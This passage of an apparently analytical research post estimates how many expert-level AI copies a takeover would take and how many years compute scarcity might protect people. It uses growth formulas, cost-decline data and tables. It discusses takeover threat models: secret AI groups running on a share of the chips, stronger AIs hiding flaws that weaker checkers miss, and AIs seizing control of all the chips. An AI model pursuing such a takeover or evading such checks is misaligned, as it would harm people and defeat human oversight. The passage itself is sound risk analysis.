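One possible conclusion is that no headcount is low enough to be safe. If a small group of AIs could find a weapon, a security hole or a plan that no human group would find, the danger could be large even if N were tiny. Someone who believes in scarcity can reply that ability also requires computation, so a shortage of chips would limit the number of brilliant ideas just as it limits the number of workers. On this view, N\* still exists but applies to tokens of the best models.

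OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gives some idea of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model, so the true cost may have been quite different.

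Using 130 billion tokens in 88 hours averages about 410,000 tokens a second. With long inputs, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced 100 to 150 million tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. Even if each token from the unreleased model took ten times as much computing, the same chips could have supported 24 to 37 efforts of this size at once.

A hidden group with a thousandth of the world's computing power would be much more constrained. It could produce perhaps 100,000 tokens a second from such a model, so one effort of this size would take it about 15 days, assuming that a smaller team working for longer could do it. This limit would stop the group from attempting many very hard tasks at once, but not from attempting one. The protection therefore depends on whether a takeover needs one breakthrough or dozens.

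A headcount would also give poor warning of the change Greenblatt describes, in which expert-level AIs become plentiful while far more capable ones are scarce. Suppose a developer can run 20,000 expert-level AIs and moves a tenth of its chips to stronger AIs that each need 100 times as much computing power. It can now run 18,000 expert-level AIs and 20 of the stronger ones. The danger may well have risen, even though the number of copies has dropped by almost 10%.

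### Outnumbered by weaker AIs

The last argument that scarcity would protect people is that very able AIs would be few while people had a great many weaker AIs working for them. One forum commenter predicted that everyone on Earth would have thousands of agents before the first AI as able as von Neumann appeared, so it would be outnumbered 70 trillion to one. The hardware for that is a long way off. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could run about 29 million copies of Kimi K2.6, or one for every 280 people.

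But a less extreme ratio is quite plausible. If the strongest AIs had 1% of the chips and each copy used 100 times as much computing power as a weaker one, the weaker AIs would outnumber them by 9,900 to one.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to think that the weaker AIs might not be much weaker. It compares a model whose training budget grows 3.6-fold each year with one that always gets $1,000. The model with the growing budget pulls ahead at first, but extra computing helps it less and less, and the gap eventually shrinks. However, the gap is measured in "loss", which is how badly a model predicts text, and a small difference in loss could still separate a model that can find a security hole from one that can't. A takeover attempt could also come when the gap is at its largest.

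How much numbers help depends on the contest. A chess grandmaster can beat ten mediocre players at once, because each of them has to find good moves alone and adding more players doesn't improve any of the games. Extra guards do help protect a data centre, because any one of them can raise the alarm.

Weaker AIs can also check work that they could not have done. After the unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, the significantly less capable GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into a formal language so that a computer could verify it. Being outnumbered would seriously handicap a few hostile AIs if people could check everything their best AIs produced this way. But unlike a proof, a business plan or a million lines of new software comes with no exact statement of what it must do, so a stronger AI could hide a flaw in it that thousands of copies of a weaker model would all miss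 for the same reason.

The weaker AIs would also have to be checking. In the sepsis experiment, the teams tested their finished programs less often than single agents did, despite having nine times as many agents to do the testing.

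## How the choice of threshold changes the years of protection

Suppose the chips can support N0 human-equivalents on the day AI first reaches the required ability, and that this number multiplies by g every year. After t years it is N0 × g^t. Protection lasts until that equals the takeover threshold N\*, so the number of years is

T = log(N\* / N0) / log(g)

The years of protection equal the number of tenfold steps between the starting population, N0, and the threshold, multiplied by the time each step takes. A threshold a thousand times larger than N0 is three steps away. The time per step depends only on the growth rate. It is 2.4 years if the population multiplies by 2.6 each year, and 0.6 years if it multiplies by 50.

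Raising the threshold from 1 million AIs to 10 million adds as much time as raising it from 100 million to 1 billion, even though the first change adds only 9 million AIs to the threshold and the second adds 900 million.

With Greenblatt's estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents as N0, the years of protection are:

| Yearly growth (g) | Years per tenfold step | N\* = 100,000 | N\* = 1 million | N\* = 100 million |
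|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A million is about half the size of Walmart's staff or the American armed forces, and 100 million is somewhat less than the American full-time workforce. Raising the threshold from a million to 100 million adds almost five years of protection at the slowest growth rate and about 14 months at the fastest. Growth matters about as much as the threshold. A threshold of a million with growth of 2.6 gives 4.1 years of protection, which is longer than the 2.8 years from a threshold of 100 million with growth of 20.

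### When the chips could already support enough AIs

If N0 is larger than N\*, there is no protection. Greenblatt's N0 of 20,000 exceeds the roughly 10,000 employees of the frontier laboratories, so using that headcount as the threshold gives zero years of protection at every growth rate in the table.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in October 2025, so any threshold below 7 million gives zero years of protection. A threshold of 100 million would still leave 1.7 years at a growth factor of 4.6, or eight months at 50. At a growth factor of 4.6, the formula would put OpenAI past 1 million about 15 months before October 2025, but a million AIs put nobody in danger in 2024. Even the 7 million workers existed only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, and a takeover would require much more than that. Any protection came from the models' lack of ability rather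 than a lack of chips. The release of a single model could end that protection, and counting chips doesn't help to predict when.

The chips now on order could support many more copies. Li and Bye projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits production of AI chips, and used them to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027. Top-tier agents running nonstop on those chips would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents running on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

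If an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, even the low estimate for top-tier agents is above 100 million human-equivalents. A developer with 12% of the chips could run 17 to 84 million, and a group with 1% could run 1.4 to 7 million, so a threshold of 1 million would offer no protection in either case.

### Where the growth factors come from

The two lower factors apply if only the chips improve. The world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and Li found that its capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6. These rates suit someone who expects a day of top-level expert work to keep needing as much computation as it did when AI first managed it.

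Greenblatt expects much faster growth because AI software keeps getting more efficient. His example is GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4. It was roughly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and, in his view, perhaps about as capable overall, which works out to an improvement of about 20-fold per year. He admits that he picked a striking example and that it probably includes some easy gains. But he also expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal, and he thinks the first expert-level AIs will use computation wastefully, leaving much room for improvement. He therefore guesses that the number of human-equivalents will grow more than 20-fold per year.

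The factor of 50 has less support. Greenblatt uses it to show that even if progress is "just" 50-fold, 20,000 human-equivalents would grow to a million in a year. Neither factor explicitly includes growth in spending. If a developer's spending also triples every year, as he assumes, a 20-fold gain in efficiency would make the population grow 60-fold.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) provides better evidence than a single pair of models. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold per year for games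 and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that costs fell 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual decline. With constant spending, the number of copies would grow tenfold in 1.4 years if costs fell 5-fold per year, and in four months if they fell 900-fold. The gap is smaller in years than in growth factors, but it could still determine whether anyone has time to respond.

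The rate of decline also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new score falls 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. The formula for T assumes constant growth, so if growth slows like this, it gives dates that are too late for low thresholds and too early for high ones. Suppose spending stays the same and the rate of decline slows smoothly from 75 to 4.7 over two years, then stays there. Going from 20,000 to 1 million then takes 1.1 years, compared with 1.5 at a steady 13-fold per year. Going from 20,000 to 100 million takes 3.7 years instead of 3.3.

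Part of that early drop may create no extra workers. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. When the premium disappears, customers can afford more AI, but the developer's own chips do no more work. A developer running AIs for itself pays only the cost of the computing, regardless of what it charges customers.

### Counting better chips twice

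The 13-fold decline already includes better chips, because a chip that does more work per dollar makes every answer cheaper. Multiplying 13 by the growth in computing power would count that improvement a second time. The correct calculation uses spending:

g = yearly fall in the cost of the work × yearly growth in spending

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold per year, and the performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Spending on chips must therefore grow about 1.7-fold per year. For the whole world, g is then 13 × 1.7, or about 22. Multiplying by 2.5 instead would give 33.

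The leading developers are increasing their spending faster than that. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold per year. If the cost of expert work also fell 13-fold, g would be 39 for OpenAI and 52 for Anthropic. These values are close to Greenblatt's upper figure, which he derived differently.

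Starting with 20,000 human-equivalents, a developer that tripled its spending would have 780,000 after a year. If it also bought chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar, its computing power would grow about 4.5-fold. Someone who used that figure instead of the tripling in spending would get 1.2 million and wrongly conclude that the developer had already passed a threshold of 1 million. The mistake is easy to make but not very serious here, because the developer would reach the threshold only about five weeks later than this calculation implies.

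People who start with chips can make a similar mistake by counting hardware gains twice. Growth of 2.6 or 4.6 already includes both better hardware and more of it, so only savings from better software should be added.

Spending can't grow this fast for long. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion per year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Three more years of 4-fold annual growth would bring this to more than $2.5 trillion per year. A growth factor of 50 is therefore plausible for a threshold about a year away, but much less plausible for one four or five years away.

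### Will expert work get cheaper as fast as test questions?

Benchmark questions are short and have known answers, whereas an expert project can last months, and much of the work may be finding out what went wrong. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. The reader expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year, which seems likely, although the reader had no data. AIs working against people would not need anyone's approval but would still have to check their work.

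*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant model capability fell about 40% per year (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. At a 40% annual decline, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as many tokens each year. If worldwide spending also grew by a factor of 1.7 per year, g would be about 2.8, which is close to the slowest row of the table.

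Zhu's index follows typical prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can do the job. Their method suits this question better because somebody trying to run as many AIs as possible would do the same. It also accounts for some models using fewer tokens, which a price per token leaves out. Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks too, but the results were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. Zhu says the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

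If older models could not do a job at all and newer ones can do some of it, there is no earlier price from which to calculate a growth factor. This may be the case for long research projects. GPT-5 made no real progress in METR's NanoGPT speedrun at any cost, but GPT-5.5 did.

New abilities also seem to be expensive when they first appear. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He estimated how well the new model would have done with the same number of tokens as the old one, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science benchmark, and 82% and 92% on two mathematics benchmarks. It used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each use cost up to 30 times as much.

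This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord would like to see the same comparison between successive generations of reasoning models. But if the first expert-level AIs cost 30 times more to run for this reason, N0 would be 30 times smaller. That would add 2.2 years of protection at a growth factor of 4.6, or about 10 months at a growth factor of 50.

The higher growth factor seems more appropriate in that case. Greenblatt argues that an AI that reaches expert level by reasoning at enormous length leaves a lot of room for savings, and in Roodman and Bye's figures, prices fall fastest just after a new score becomes possible. A small N0 and a large g therefore probably go together. The longest protection in the table, 8.9 years, rests on the least plausible combination of assumptions, that expert-level AI starts out extremely expensive and that nobody then finds a way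 to make it use less computation.

Each new ability also has its own period of protection. If a takeover requires something harder than expert work, cheap AI copies that can do only expert work don't count toward N\*, and the period begins when AI gains the harder ability.

### The other assumptions, measured in years

The formula can convert any uncertainty about the AI population into years of protection. An assumption that could change N0 by a factor of ten could lengthen or shorten the period of protection by the time the population takes to grow tenfold.

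| Change in assumption | Factor | Years at g = 4.6 | Years at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 needs 8 million tokens per workday instead of 800,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Agents' inputs are 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000 | 40 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| The AIs hold 1% of the chips instead of all of them | 100 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| An hour of expert work costs $3,000 instead of $6 | 500 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's workforce is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval instead of the top | 750 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
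| Pizarro's 168 men, scaled up to today's population | 820 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The last row changes N\*, and the others change N0. At a growth factor of 4.6, the period of protection varies by 4.3 years across Epoch AI's interval of 400,000 to 300 million workers. That difference is longer than the 2.6 years of protection shown in the first table for a threshold of 1 million.

When several assumptions change together, their years can be added as long as the assumptions are independent. Some of these overlap. Epoch AI's interval already includes uncertainty about tokens per workday, so adding those two rows would count some of that uncertainty twice.

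The share of chips makes the largest difference for AIs acting in secret. If OpenAI's chips could support 7 million human-equivalents, AIs with 1% of the chips would have 70,000. At a growth factor of 4.6 per year, they would take 1.7 years to reach the threshold of 1 million. But this assumes that their share stays at 1%. If they could gain control of all the chips, they would pass the threshold immediately.

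The period of protection also depends on when AI reaches the required ability, because N0 is larger if that happens later. In Greenblatt's calculation, if expert-level AI arrived a year later at the same cost, spending would have tripled and N0 would be 60,000 instead of 20,000. At a growth factor of 4.6, this would cut the period of protection by about 8.6 months, so the year's delay would postpone when the population reaches the threshold by less than three and a half months.

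### "For how long?"

A commenter on *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* asked how long expert-level AIs would stay scarce. The commenter argued that if faster research made them much cheaper within three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same as if they had never been scarce. Greenblatt replied that three months or less seemed plausible, but he disagreed about the outcome because the same drop in costs might let developers run substantially superhuman AIs for what expert-level AIs had cost before.

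Three months is much shorter than any of the times in the first table for a threshold of 1 million. A population of 20,000 that grows 50-fold per year reaches only about 53,000 in three months. Even with the fastest price decline that Roodman and Bye measured and spending growing 4-fold per year, it reaches about 83,000. To reach 1 million in three months, it would have to grow 50-fold in that time, which is a rate of more than 6 million-fold per year.

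So Greenblatt must be assuming either a much lower threshold or much faster research. The second seems more likely, since he expects AI to speed up AI research. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the 13-fold decline, which leaves about 8.7 for better software and everything else. If software progressed twice as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of gains, so this factor would be 8.7², or 76. Computing power would still grow 2.5-fold.

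| Pace of software progress | Growth factor | Time from 20,000 to 1 million | Time from 20,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 2.5 | 4.3 years | 9.3 years |
| As in recent years | 22 | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Twice as fast | 190 | 9 months | 1.6 years |
| Ten times as fast | About 6 billion | 2 months | 4.5 months |

On these assumptions, protection against a threshold of 1 million would last only three months if software progress were about seven times faster than in recent years. The required speedup is probably higher, because some of the 8.7 comes from shrinking profit margins, which research doesn't speed up. For comparison, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate in October 2026. The bottom row is also an extrapolation far beyond anything that has happened. Software improvements may reach a limit long before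 they make expert work billions of times cheaper, though a 50-fold saving is well within what has happened before.

Greenblatt forecasts very fast growth only if compute doesn't become a bottleneck for the research, and there are good reasons to think it might. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so a developer that reaches expert-level AI this year can't get many more of them within a protection period of three months, or even a year. It would have to rely on chips already installed or on order, at a time when chips are scarce, and would need some of them for experiments.

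But a chip shortage would have to slow software progress as well as hardware growth to make much difference. If the world's computing power stopped growing but software kept improving at its recent pace, the population would still grow 8.7-fold per year. Reaching 1 million copies would take 1.8 years instead of 1.3, and reaching 100 million would take 3.9 instead of 2.8. Stopping software progress while chip production continued would delay the first threshold by three years and the second by more than six.

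Growth would probably speed up gradually. Suppose the population multiplies by 4.6 in the first year after AI reaches expert level, by 20 in the second, and by 50 in each year after that. Starting from 20,000, it passes 1 million after 1.8 years and 100 million just after the end of the third year. At a constant 4.6, it would reach the same thresholds after 2.6 and 5.6 years. The acceleration shortens the time to the lower threshold by about nine months and the time to the higher one by more than two and a half years, because most of the growth toward the higher one happens after research has sped up.

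Faster research therefore weakens the scarcity argument most when its supporters set a high threshold. Raising N\* from 1 million to 100 million adds three years of protection if the growth factor stays at 4.6, but only about 15 months if growth accelerates in this way. If software progress were ten times as fast as it has been, the same increase in N\* would add less than three months.
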